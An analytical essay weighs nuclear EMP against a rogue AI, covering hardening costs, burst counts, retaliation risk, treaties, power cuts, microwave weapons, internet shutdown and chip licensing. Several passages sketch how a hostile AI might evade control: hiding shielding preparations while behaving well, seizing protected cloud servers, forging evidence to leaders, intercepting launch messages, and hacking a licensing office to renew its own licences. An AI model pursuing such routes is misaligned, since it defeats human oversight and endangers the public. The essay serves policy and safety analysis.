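Protection costs much less to build in than to add later. *Costs for Hardening against Attacks*, an extract on the website of the vendor Best EMP Solutions, gives two estimates for new facilities, 3% to 4% and 5% to 10%, and two for existing ones, 10% to 20% and more than 30%. The lower estimate in each pair comes from William Radasky, who was also a principal author of CISA's guidelines, so the rough agreement between his 3% to 4% and CISA's 1% to 5% is not independent confirmation.

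Surge arresters to protect a large transformer cost under $80,000 installed, according to the trade publication Domestic Preparedness. The transformer itself costs $3 million to $10 million, so the arresters add at most about 1% to 3% to the cost.

The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force quotes a total of $5 billion to $50 billion for protecting the American power grid and other critical infrastructure. It considers complete protection unlikely because resources are limited. The tenfold range suggests that nobody has priced the work in detail. Utilities have reason to fear the upper end, since nearly all their substations are already built and would have to be retrofitted. Horton told EPRI Journal that the military's measures were "very costly" and not designed for substations.

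### Nineteen substations

EPRI ran its pilot projects partly to find out the real costs. By November 2020, it was working with utilities at 19 substations. Fourteen projects had moved from assessing how a pulse would affect their sites to design. One, at CenterPoint Energy in Houston, was complete and in service.

CenterPoint put its relays inside a shielded module in the control building. In the yard, shielded boxes inside the circuit-breaker cabinets turn measurements into digital signals and send them to the relays over optical fibre. The fibre replaces long copper cables that would carry a surge straight to the relays. EPRI tested the module at 50 kV/m and found that the system withstood both the field and injected surges.

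One finished substation shows that the engineering works, but it is weak evidence of how fast a whole country could copy it. *A Cost-Effective Plan to Harden Existing Facilities*, published in *In Compliance*, describes the large number of critical buildings as the basic problem. The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force objected that EPRI's recommendations would leave large transformers, generating equipment, communications and emergency microgrids vulnerable. EPRI has since begun work on some of these gaps, including the controls of the power stations that would restart a dead grid.

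### What American policy has achieved since 2019

The White House's *Executive Order 13865* (March 2019) made preparing for electromagnetic pulses national policy. It required departments to identify the most vulnerable infrastructure, review the test data, try out protection and write a plan. If they had met every deadline, the Department of Homeland Security would have had a plan for protecting the most vulnerable systems by about the end of 2020. But the order did not require private companies to protect anything, and all of the work depended on Congress funding it.

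In its *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Program Status Report* (August 2020), DHS acknowledged that its models for deciding what to protect had taken longer than expected. It would test vulnerable components "as funding becomes available". The Department of Energy's benchmark pulse, due in March 2020, came out in 2021.

The federal emergency agency had hardened radio facilities so that a president could still address the public after a pulse. DHS described a pilot in San Antonio, Texas, intended to show how a whole region could withstand one, and a joint project to check that the main safety features of nuclear power plants would keep working. DHS's *Electromagnetic Pulse Shielding Mitigations* (2022) sets out best practices based on the public warning system, according to Nextgov's *DHS Report Offers Electromagnetic Pulse Protection Measures for Critical Infrastructure* (2022).

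These preparations are still advised rather than required. The Secure the Grid Coalition (2025), a campaign group, complained that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had rejected a petition for new rules that May, and called the grid's protection against E3-like currents "woefully inadequate". The federal government's next big intervention in grid equipment, an executive order of August 2026, was instead a response to worries about supply chains, cyberattacks and foreign access. It lets the Department of Energy block or reverse purchases of certain foreign-made equipment, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The order could slow recovery from a pulse if it made imported transformers harder to buy before American factories could replace them.

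*EMP Protection of Civilian Critical Infrastructure (2024)* asks why civilian infrastructure remains unprotected anywhere in the world after 50 years of study and dozens of standards. Houston's substation and the hardened radio stations are exceptions. By 2026 the United States had a benchmark, good technical advice and some working examples, but most of its civilian systems were still exposed.

### Who would gain from more protection?

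Current protections suit a government that wants to keep giving orders after a pulse. CISA's examples of systems that need the highest level of protection include nuclear command and presidential conferencing. Those systems might survive a pulse that disabled the water pumps and telephone exchanges everyone else relies on.

An AI would have much less to protect. Suppose it needs one data centre that costs $10 billion to build. Military-grade protection, at 5% of that cost, would add $500 million, which is a tenth of the lowest estimate for protecting American infrastructure and a hundredth of the highest. If the AI only wanted to preserve a working copy of itself, a shielded rack and a protected generator might be enough. The generator would still need more fuel after the first month, so shielding alone would not make the AI independent of people.

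A shielded data centre would not necessarily look suspicious, either. CISA notes that the same measures help to stop eavesdroppers from picking up the faint signals that computers emit, so any company with secrets has a good reason to install them. The AI might not have to build anything if it could break into servers that somebody else had protected. HSToday reports that DHS's 2022 advice covers cloud providers' servers, and protecting those would also protect any AI running on them.

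The defenders could improve their position by first protecting things that people need and an AI does not, such as water pumps and hospital equipment. Deciding whether to protect the grid is harder. *Ensuring Electricity Infrastructure Resilience Against Deliberate Electromagnetic Threats* (Humphreys, 2022) explains that observers worry most about electricity because it keeps the other essential services running. But the grid also powers data centres, so if it survived the pulse, the AI would still have a power supply, and the defenders would again have to hope that the pulse had destroyed the chips.

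Forum commenter voyantvoid, in *voyantvoid's Shortform*, wondered about attaching long cables to GPUs to make them easier to destroy. In principle this is a sensible response to Vermeer's third condition, because it would increase the damage to AI hardware without increasing the damage to water pumps. Behind 20 dB of shielding, a two-metre cable lying along the field could pick up about 10,000 volts from the benchmark pulse. But chips already in use would not have the cables, ordinary electrical surges might destroy some of the modified chips, and a person or robot could cut the cables off. A government that could make every owner fit a cable could probably make them fit a shutdown mechanism instead.

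Some preparation is worthwhile even if no one ever fires the weapon. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that countries able to withstand and recover from AI-caused disruption could overtake those that developed advanced AI first. Stored fuel, food and spare parts would help after a cyberattack or a storm as well as after a pulse. A welded steel room is a narrower investment because it doesn't protect against hacking.

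### Would the threat alone be enough?

*AI Takeover Failsafes* suggests that the weapon could be valuable even if nobody used it. An AI that knew about the option would have to take it into account, much as governments take each other's nuclear weapons into account. In the simplest version of this argument, the AI holds back if

$$p \times L > G$$

where $p$ is the chance it gives to the defenders firing, $L$ is what it would lose if they did, and $G$ is what it expects to gain by turning on people. Suppose it would lose 100 units, expects to gain 5, and puts the chance of an attack at 10%. The expected loss is 10, so it holds back. If it then protects enough of its equipment to cut the loss to 30, the expected loss falls to 3 and the threat no longer works.

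The same page lists shielded computers, underground data centres and computing in space as countermeasures. An AI could prepare for the threat quietly and behave well until it had finished. It might also try to disable the launch systems first.

The threat to set off a pulse is also hard to believe if the AI can maintain itself without people, because the pulse would mainly hurt the defenders and the AI could work that out too. The threat would be more believable if the defenders had protected their own water, power and hospitals, which is a reason for hardening them apart from surviving an enemy's attack. Against an AI that still depended on people, the threat might well work, but so would threatening to cut off its electricity, and cutting it off would do the defenders far less harm.

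Deterrence also assumes that the AI cares about its own survival, or at least needs to survive to get what it wants. An AI that could finish its task before the defenders identified it would have little reason to hold back. One that did take the threat seriously could base its defenses on the US military's standard for EMP protection, which has been public since 1998.

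## How many detonations would it take, and how would other nuclear powers respond?

Vermeer roughly estimates that a worldwide attack would take about 150 nuclear detonations. The United States has some 3,700 warheads, so his second condition, that there are enough suitable weapons, is easier to meet than his fourth, that other nuclear powers don't respond with a massive attack of their own. Those powers would see dozens of missiles launched and have only minutes to guess the reason for the launch.

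### Counting the bursts

Vermeer counts only the ground where the field exceeds 75% of its peak. Against the 50 kV/m benchmark, that means at least 37.5 kV/m. He estimates that one burst covers on the order of 100,000 km² this strongly, an area about the size of South Korea. The number of bursts is then

$$N \approx \frac{\text{area to cover}}{\text{area of strong field per burst}}$$

The contiguous United States covers about 8.0 million km², which gives 80 bursts, within Vermeer's range of 50 to 100. For a global attack, he supposes that the pulse must reach a tenth of the world's 150 million km² of land:

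$$N \approx \frac{15{,}000{,}000}{100{,}000} = 150$$

The figure of one-tenth of the land is an assumption, which Vermeer calls an extreme notional example, and it isn't based on where the world's computers are. An AI with a working copy in the other nine-tenths would survive. Covering all the land would take 1,500 bursts.

A government that knew where its targets were would need far fewer detonations. Vermeer assumes there would be enough weapons for a small set of targets, such as all of one nation's data centres.

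### Why people say one weapon is enough

Pry told Congress in 2014 that a single weapon could cause catastrophic damage across the entire contiguous United States. The EMP Commission wrote more cautiously in 2004 that "one or a few" detonations could disrupt or damage electronics over much of the country. Vermeer's estimate is 50 to 100 detonations, and it differs from Pry's mainly because they use different thresholds of field strength.

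Pry (2017), in *Nuclear EMP Attack Scenarios and Combined-Arms Cyber Warfare*, treats several thousand volts per metre as enough to endanger any unprotected system. A field of 5 kV/m would qualify, and Vermeer's threshold is 7.5 times that. If any exposure at all counts, the number of bursts falls further:

| What counts as covered | Area per burst | Bursts for the contiguous US |
|---|---|---|
| Field above 75% of its peak | About 100,000 km² | 50 to 100 |
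| Any exposure, from a burst below 100 km | Can exceed 1 million km² | About 8, at 1 million km² each |
| Any exposure, from Starfish Prime's height | About 15 million km² | About 1 |

The wide coverage in the last row comes with a weaker field. Savage and colleagues explain that above about 100 km, a higher burst exposes more ground but produces a weaker field.

Pry also overstates how evenly the field spreads. His general rule is that the field at the outer edge is about half the peak. If so, the average over the whole area would be more than half the peak, but in Savage's sample burst it was 10.4% of the peak.

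The lower threshold is reasonable for some kinds of harm, such as crashed computers in emergency call centres or a blackout across several states. Burning out an AI's processors is much harder, and inside a shielded building even Vermeer's 37.5 kV/m would probably leave most of them intact. The processors might still be working after eighty bursts, even though the first could already harm people.

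### How rough the estimate is

Vermeer worked out the 100,000 km² himself from a figure in Savage's report, and the size and shape of the strong region vary with the weapon and the place. The global total would be 300 bursts if the true area were half as large, or 75 if it were twice as large.

Dividing one area by another also assumes that the strong regions fit together without gaps or overlaps. Even if they were perfect circles, the most efficient arrangement would need

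$$\frac{2\pi}{3\sqrt{3}} \approx 1.21$$

times the area of the ground, which raises 80 bursts to about 97. The real regions are curved bands, so the waste would probably be greater.

The bursts would also have to be spaced in time, because each one leaves the air below it ionised, which weakens the next pulse. Vermeer says nobody knows how long the gaps would need to be. 150 bursts would take about two and a half hours with one-minute gaps, or about 25 hours with ten-minute gaps. Bursts over different continents presumably wouldn't need these gaps between them, so the whole attack could be much shorter. But any delay would give the AI time to switch off or disconnect equipment in places not yet hit, and other governments time to watch the attack approach.

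### Are there enough warheads?

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, of which 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use. SIPRI (2026), the Swedish peace research institute that published their work, puts the American stockpile at 3,700, including 1,770 deployed with missiles and aircraft. An attack with 150 warheads would use about 4% of that stockpile. Russia, with 4,400, is the only other country for which 150 would be a small share. For China, 150 warheads would be nearly a quarter of the stockpile, and for Britain two-thirds.

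These totals don't show how many warheads would be suitable or how quickly anyone could use them this way. Vermeer assumes that the designs and delivery vehicles exist or that the government could practically acquire them.

### What the launches would look like from Moscow or Beijing

Early-warning satellites detect the hot exhaust of a rising missile, usually within about a minute. Ground radars detect the missile later and calculate where it is heading. Together they can show how many missiles are in flight, where they came from and roughly where they are going, but not what a missile carries, how high its warhead will explode or why anyone launched it.

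A missile meant to explode in space over Russia could look much like one meant to destroy a Russian city until it exploded. Even the explosion might not reassure anyone, because Cold War planners feared that a first strike would open with high-altitude bursts to disrupt radars and communications before the other warheads landed. A missile aimed at one country may also cross another, since the shortest path from the American Midwest to much of China passes over Russia.

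A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia. One fired from a submarine near the coast may take less than 15. Officers have to detect the launch, check it and reach their leader, who might then have ten minutes or less to decide how to respond. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads, nearly all of them Russian or American, are on ballistic missiles on high alert, so Russia could respond within that time. China is developing an early-warning system and may have begun to deploy a few warheads on its missiles.

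The American president could telephone to explain, but he would have to persuade a foreign leader who had good reason to suspect a trick. Once the bursts began, the call might not get through. CSIS notes that ionised air can disrupt radio signals for seconds to hours, depending on the frequency.

Two false alarms suggest how leaders might react. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a mistake, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. In 1995 Russian radar crews detected a scientific rocket launched from Norway to study the northern lights, and the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin. Norway had told Russia in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews. Both times, the small number of missiles was a good reason to doubt the warning, and leaders would not have that reason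 if dozens of real missiles were in the air.

### Would they really retaliate?

CSIS argues that a high-altitude burst is less provocative than a nuclear explosion near the ground, because no blast or significant radiation reaches people below. Pry goes further and says potential adversaries don't appear to regard an EMP attack as nuclear warfare.

Pry's evidence comes mostly from foreign military writings about using EMP against an enemy, which are a poor guide to how the writers would view an attack on their own countries. Some of it suggests they would consider such an attack grave. He quotes a 1996 article in the Chinese army's newspaper that likens a surprise attack on command systems, using EMP and other weapons, to Pearl Harbor. He also describes a 1999 meeting in Vienna at which Vladimir Lukin, a senior Russian parliamentarian, told members of the US Congress, evidently as a grave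 threat, that Russia could hypothetically retaliate for the bombing of Yugoslavia with an EMP burst over the United States.

CSIS has a stronger case, but it compares one high burst with one low one. It suggests, for instance, that a country might choose a lower altitude to avoid damaging the satellites that support an opponent's nuclear command, which could alarm the opponent. A global attack on an AI would involve many bursts and would black out cities in countries that had not agreed to it. Vermeer thinks that without communication and credible signals of intent, such an attack would look exactly like a pre-emptive strike, and that even partner nations might respond in kind.

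There are reasons for restraint. A leader who waited would see that no warheads were landing, and would know that retaliation would bring thousands of American warheads in return. If the AI was already attacking Russia or China too, their leaders might even welcome the attempt. But everyone who could retaliate would have to show this restraint. If each of $n$ powers independently has a probability $p$ of retaliating, the chance that at least one does is

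$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each of three powers independently has a 10% chance of retaliating, the chance that at least one does is about 27%. Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of destroying civilisation if nobody fires, and that nuclear war would be equally bad. The pulse would then have to cut the AI's chance to about 31% to leave humanity's odds unchanged, before counting any harm from the blackouts. The inputs are invented, but the calculation shows that a fairly small risk of retaliation could cancel out a substantial benefit.

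Russia and China would have less reason to think they were under attack if the United States exploded the weapons only over its own territory, though Canada and Mexico would still receive part of the pulse. Americans would then suffer most of the harm, and any copies of the AI overseas would keep running.

### Could the nuclear powers agree in advance?

Vermeer concludes that coordination and planning before a crisis could reduce the risks. An agreement on HEMP would need to specify at least what evidence proves that an AI is out of control, who may fire, how many missiles they may launch and over which countries. Observers at the launch sites could count the missiles. The countries beneath the detonations would want a say in the agreement, and probably a promise of food and replacement transformers.

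Some procedures for giving notice of a launch already exist. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a strategic ballistic missile, including the launch and impact areas. They designed this procedure for routine tests. In an AI emergency, a day might be too long to wait, and the AI might intercept the message.

Trust is a bigger obstacle. A country planning a real first strike could claim it was fighting a rogue AI, so every other government would want proof before it stood down its own missiles. Current conditions for such trust are poor. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and Kristensen and Korda report that nuclear-armed states are generally becoming less open about their arsenals.

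An agreement strong enough to make the launches safe would also make them less necessary, because governments that trusted each other's evidence and admitted each other's observers could instead agree to shut down the data centres in their own countries. Vermeer similarly argues that partners that had planned beforehand could act locally and quickly instead of relying on one country's global attack.

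### What the treaties forbid

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear tests and "any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, so a literal reading would forbid the attack. But President Kennedy assured the Senate that the treaty did not limit a president's authority to use nuclear weapons in defence of the United States and its allies. Nobody has tested whether that exception would cover an attack on software running in countries at peace with the United States. A party can withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must give three months' notice.

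The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit or stationing them in space. Lawyers generally accept that a missile passing briefly through space does neither, so an attack launched from the ground probably wouldn't break that rule. Keeping the weapons in orbit for an emergency would break it. CSIS quotes an American defence official's warning about a Russian satellite weapon of this kind. The treaty also requires countries to consult others before doing anything in space that might seriously interfere with those countries' activities, which would include a burst that ruined their satellites.

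The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996 bars nuclear explosions for military or civilian purposes but has not taken effect, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. It needs ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of those ratifications are missing, The Korea Times reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty at divisive time* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed the treaty but not ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing.

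Treaties would probably not stop a government that thought human survival was at stake. They have more effect before such a crisis, because the 1963 test ban prohibits the test burst that Vermeer says would be the only way to learn how well the weapon works.

### What if the AI wants the missiles to fly?

A hostile AI might see a nuclear war as useful if it had shielded sites and robots to maintain them. The war could destroy the governments and armies opposing it and leave enough of its own equipment to rebuild. War would be much riskier for an AI that still needed people to run power stations. As an AI became more self-sufficient, its opponents would be more tempted to use the pulse as a last resort, but the AI might also gain more from the war that followed.

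A hostile AI might not need access to any launch system. Kristensen and Korda write that AI already contributes to many nuclear command systems, though secrecy makes the details uncertain. Analysts assume that it mainly does support work, such as predicting maintenance, running training simulators and routine monitoring, and that it has no authority to launch. But the people with that authority rely on their screens and advisers for information. A hostile AI could forge evidence that it had spread to thousands of data centres, or imitate a general's voice. It could also let the United States launch an attack on it, then block or alter the messages explaining the launch to Moscow.

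Vermeer takes the threat as genuine, so his analysis doesn't address this kind of deception. If a genuine emergency and a convincing fake are equally likely, leaders who fire whenever the evidence convinces them will be wrong half the time. Paper records, independent inspections of the affected computers and face-to-face meetings between envoys would make deception harder. But each takes hours or days, and the case for HEMP depends on there being no time for slower measures.

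## Could a narrower method do the same job?

A narrower method could do the same job in most cases where the defenders know which machines the AI is using. They could cut the power instead, which Vermeer thinks would cause less collateral damage and carry less risk of massive retaliation. HEMP is worth considering only when the AI has spread so widely that nobody can list the buildings it is running in.

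Even then, Vermeer's 150 bursts would cover only a tenth of the world's land, so the defenders would need to know where to aim them. If they knew that the AI was somewhere in northern Virginia, they could black out that region instead. A deliberate blackout would hurt many of the same people, but grid operators would open the circuit breakers themselves, leaving relays, transformers and pumps undamaged. They could start restoring power as soon as the AI was gone or the alarm proved false. They could also leave hospitals and waterworks connected where these have their own supply lines.

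Unlike a pulse, a power cut requires the cooperation of whoever controls the grid. A government can usually get that cooperation at home by sending police and engineers. A pulse therefore has an advantage mainly in countries that refuse to help, and some of those countries have nuclear weapons.

The least destructive method is to pause the AI while it is still on its developer's own servers. Axios describes OpenAI's new procedure, in which an automated monitor alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. It reliably caught eight of them, sometimes caught 12 and never caught the other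 20. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, and ordinary misbehaviour may be easier to spot. But an AI that got past the monitor could copy itself to machines the developer can't pause.

### Microwave weapons

A high-power microwave weapon disables electronics with intense radio waves, without a nuclear explosion. The Congressional Research Service's *High Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and High Power Microwave (HPM) Devices* (2008) explains that these waves have higher frequencies than HEMP and that an antenna can focus them on a small area. The higher frequency makes shielding more difficult, because a wave passes easily through a gap in a metal wall once the gap is longer than about half a wavelength:

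$$\frac{\lambda}{2} = \frac{c}{2f}$$

At 3 GHz, a typical microwave frequency, half a wavelength is 5 cm. At 140 MHz, above which E1 carries relatively little energy, it is about 1.1 metres. An air vent that keeps out most of E1 may therefore let microwaves through.

The main weakness of these weapons is their short range. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2023), a briefing from the US Congress's audit office, says they can produce more than 100 megawatts, nearly 150,000 times the power of a household microwave oven, but become less effective with distance. The beam spreads as it travels, so the power reaching each square metre falls with the square of the distance. At 10 km it is 1% of the power at 1 km. HEMP largely avoids this problem because its pulse comes from a layer of air hundreds of kilometres across, directly above the targets.

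Microwave weapons are more selective than HEMP, but a wide beam still affects all the equipment in its path, and GAO warns that this includes friendly equipment. A beam aimed at a data centre might also disable the telephone exchange next door. Unlike HEMP, the beam can also hurt people directly. According to the Congressional Research Service, someone in the beam may feel a painful burning sensation, and a person too close to the emitter could die.

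Armies are developing these weapons mainly to stop drones, and the recent trials look impressive:

- **Britain.** Soldiers brought down two swarms in a single engagement at a range in west Wales, and the weapon immobilised more than 100 drones across all the trials, according to Defence Equipment & Support's *British Army uses radio waves to down drone swarms*. The weapon, an experimental model, works at up to 1 km and would cost pence per shot. Ruitenberg (2025), in *In first, British Army uses radio-wave weapon to knock out drone swarm*, reported the results that April.
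- **United States.** In June 2026 an Army prototype based on Leonidas, a system made by the company Epirus, brought down all 12 drones in a swarm at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, as Scoles (2026), in *The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms*, described.
- **Turkey.** The defence company Aselsan says its Ejderha system disabled 51 drones at once in November 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *ASELSAN says EJDERHA disables 51 drones at once*. This was a demonstration at the company's own test centre. The reported range of about 1,000 metres comes from a separate stage with only two drones, both controlled by cable.

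The United States next plans to try such weapons outside test ranges. The Pentagon has chosen four systems for a pilot programme, three lasers and the Leonidas microwave system, according to *Pentagon Selects Four Directed-Energy Systems for Counter-Drone Pilot Program* (2026). Scoles reports that the pilot will take place at five US bases.

These trials are good evidence that microwaves can stop a group of small drones about a kilometre away, but much weaker evidence that microwaves could stop a data centre. A drone that loses control for a moment may hit the ground, whereas a server that crashes can restart. The drones were also flying in the open, without concrete walls or steel racks around their electronics.

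Operators also have to identify the right target. Scoles describes two American mistakes with laser weapons in early 2026. Border officers fired at what may have been a party balloon, and two weeks later the military shot down a drone belonging to the border agency. A rogue AI's server would be harder to recognise than a drone because it looks like any other server from the outside.

Vermeer rejected microwave weapons as too hard to scale up after only an "initial, cursory examination", but simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose each weapon could disable everything within 1 km in every direction, an area of about 3.1 km². Covering the same tenth of the world's land as the 150 nuclear bursts would take

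$$N \approx \frac{15{,}000{,}000}{3.14} \approx 4.8 \text{ million weapons}$$

An aircraft could carry one weapon to many buildings in turn. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2008 that the US military expected to have drones carrying microwave weapons by 2010. But GAO wrote in 2023 that challenges had so far prevented widespread use of directed-energy weapons in general. The crews would also need a list of buildings to attack, and defenders who had one could usually cut the power instead.

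Microwave weapons would be more useful against an AI that had its own generators and robots or drones guarding them. People could use the weapons to stop the guards long enough to get inside and disconnect the servers. That might work at a few known sites without blacking out the surrounding region.

### Shutting down the internet

Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the global internet. The largest network operators could stop announcing the routes that tell traffic where to go, but most of them are probably outside the United States. The root servers, which sit at the top of the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, could be switched off. Vermeer thinks this might be easier to arrange, because nine of the 12 operators are based in the United States and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But stored copies would keep the directory working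 for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Crews could also disconnect undersea cables and the buildings where networks exchange traffic. Closing the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but more than a thousand exchanges would remain, along with satellites and private links. Any of these measures might slow the AI's spread or stop its copies from coordinating, but none would remove it from machines it already occupied. People would have to find those machines without the internet and without many of the systems that run banking, public safety and essential services.

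A shutdown would still do less lasting harm than HEMP because it needn't damage hardware, and engineers could reconnect the networks afterwards. Vermeer's other option, releasing specialised AI programs against the rogue AI, is speculative, and the defenders might lose control of those programs too.

### Off switches in the chips

Governments could prepare by requiring AI chips to have an off switch. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for chips that would run only with a valid licence. If the authorities refused to renew the licence, the chip would stop, wherever it was. Refusing a licence would be far more selective than a pulse, and the authorities could reverse a mistake by issuing a new one.

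If a chip's licence lasts 30 days, a rogue AI could keep running for up to 30 days after the authorities decide to stop it. A one-day licence would stop it within a day, but a two-day failure at the licensing office would also stop every hospital and business using those chips. The office would be an obvious target, because an AI that broke into it could renew its own licences and let the defenders' expire.

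Short licences would make an internet shutdown more effective if chips had to renew them online. Besides containing the AI, the shutdown would stop any chips cut off from the licensing office once their licences ran out. This would include the defenders' own licensed chips unless they had another way to renew.

Versions of the technology already exist, but Axios reports that the think tank says they would need stronger protection against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to agree to build the mechanism into all of those chips. Existing chips are a further problem, because an AI could run many copies of itself on them. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year and every new chip needed a licence, only an eighth of the stock would be unlicensed after three years, but that eighth would be as large as the entire stock when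 the rule began.

### Making chips easier to destroy

voyantvoid suggested long cables on GPUs as a cheaper and simpler short-term alternative to such off switches. The idea has one real attraction, which is that a plain wire contains no software to hack and needs no licensing office. But it does badly on tampering, enforcement and misuse.

Instead of cutting the cable, the owner could easily leave it attached and improve the shielding. Behind military-grade shielding of 80 dB, a two-metre cable would pick up only about 10 volts from the benchmark pulse, compared with the 10,000 it could pick up behind 20 dB. The cables would pass an inspection, and the chips would probably survive the pulse.

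Enforcement would depend on people visiting data centres. A licensed chip has to contact the authorities to keep working, but nobody can check a wire from a distance. Random inspections would catch widespread cheating fairly well. If 5% of the servers at a site had no cables, inspecting 60 at random would find at least one of them with a probability of

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 95\%$$

If the owner had altered one server out of 100,000, the same inspection would have a 0.06% chance of finding it. One server can be enough to preserve a working copy of an AI, so inspectors would have to find almost all the cheating, including at undeclared sites.

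The most serious problem is misuse, because the cables would make chips vulnerable to anyone's pulse, including a hostile country's or a terrorist group's. The defenders may also need AI chips to detect the rogue AI, repair hacked systems and coordinate their response. If the defenders followed the rule and the AI did not, the pulse would destroy their chips and spare the AI's.

The cable also does nothing until somebody fires a nuclear weapon, so the defenders would still face the blackouts and the risk of retaliation. Fewer or weaker bursts might be enough if every chip had a cable, but a remotely controlled switch on each data centre's power supply would need none. Protecting that switch from hackers would be much easier than persuading Russia and China not to respond to a missile launch.

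The table compares the methods on the assumption that each works as intended.

| Method | Reach | Selectivity | Reversibility | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEMP | About 100,000 km² of strong field per burst; weaker effects much further away | Very low | Low where equipment is damaged | Very high: long blackouts and a risk of nuclear war |
| Power cut to a data centre | One known site | High | High | Low |
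| Power cut to a region | A city to several states | Low | High if the grid restarts normally | High if it lasts more than a few days |
| Microwave weapon | About 1 km in drone trials | Moderate | Varies: some devices restart, others need repair | Usually low, but dangerous close to the emitter |
| Internet shutdown | Global in theory | Very low | High in principle | High |
| Licensed chips | Every chip with the mechanism | High | High | Low unless the licensing system fails |
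| Chips with cables, plus HEMP | Same as HEMP | Slightly better than HEMP | Very low for the chips | About the same as HEMP |
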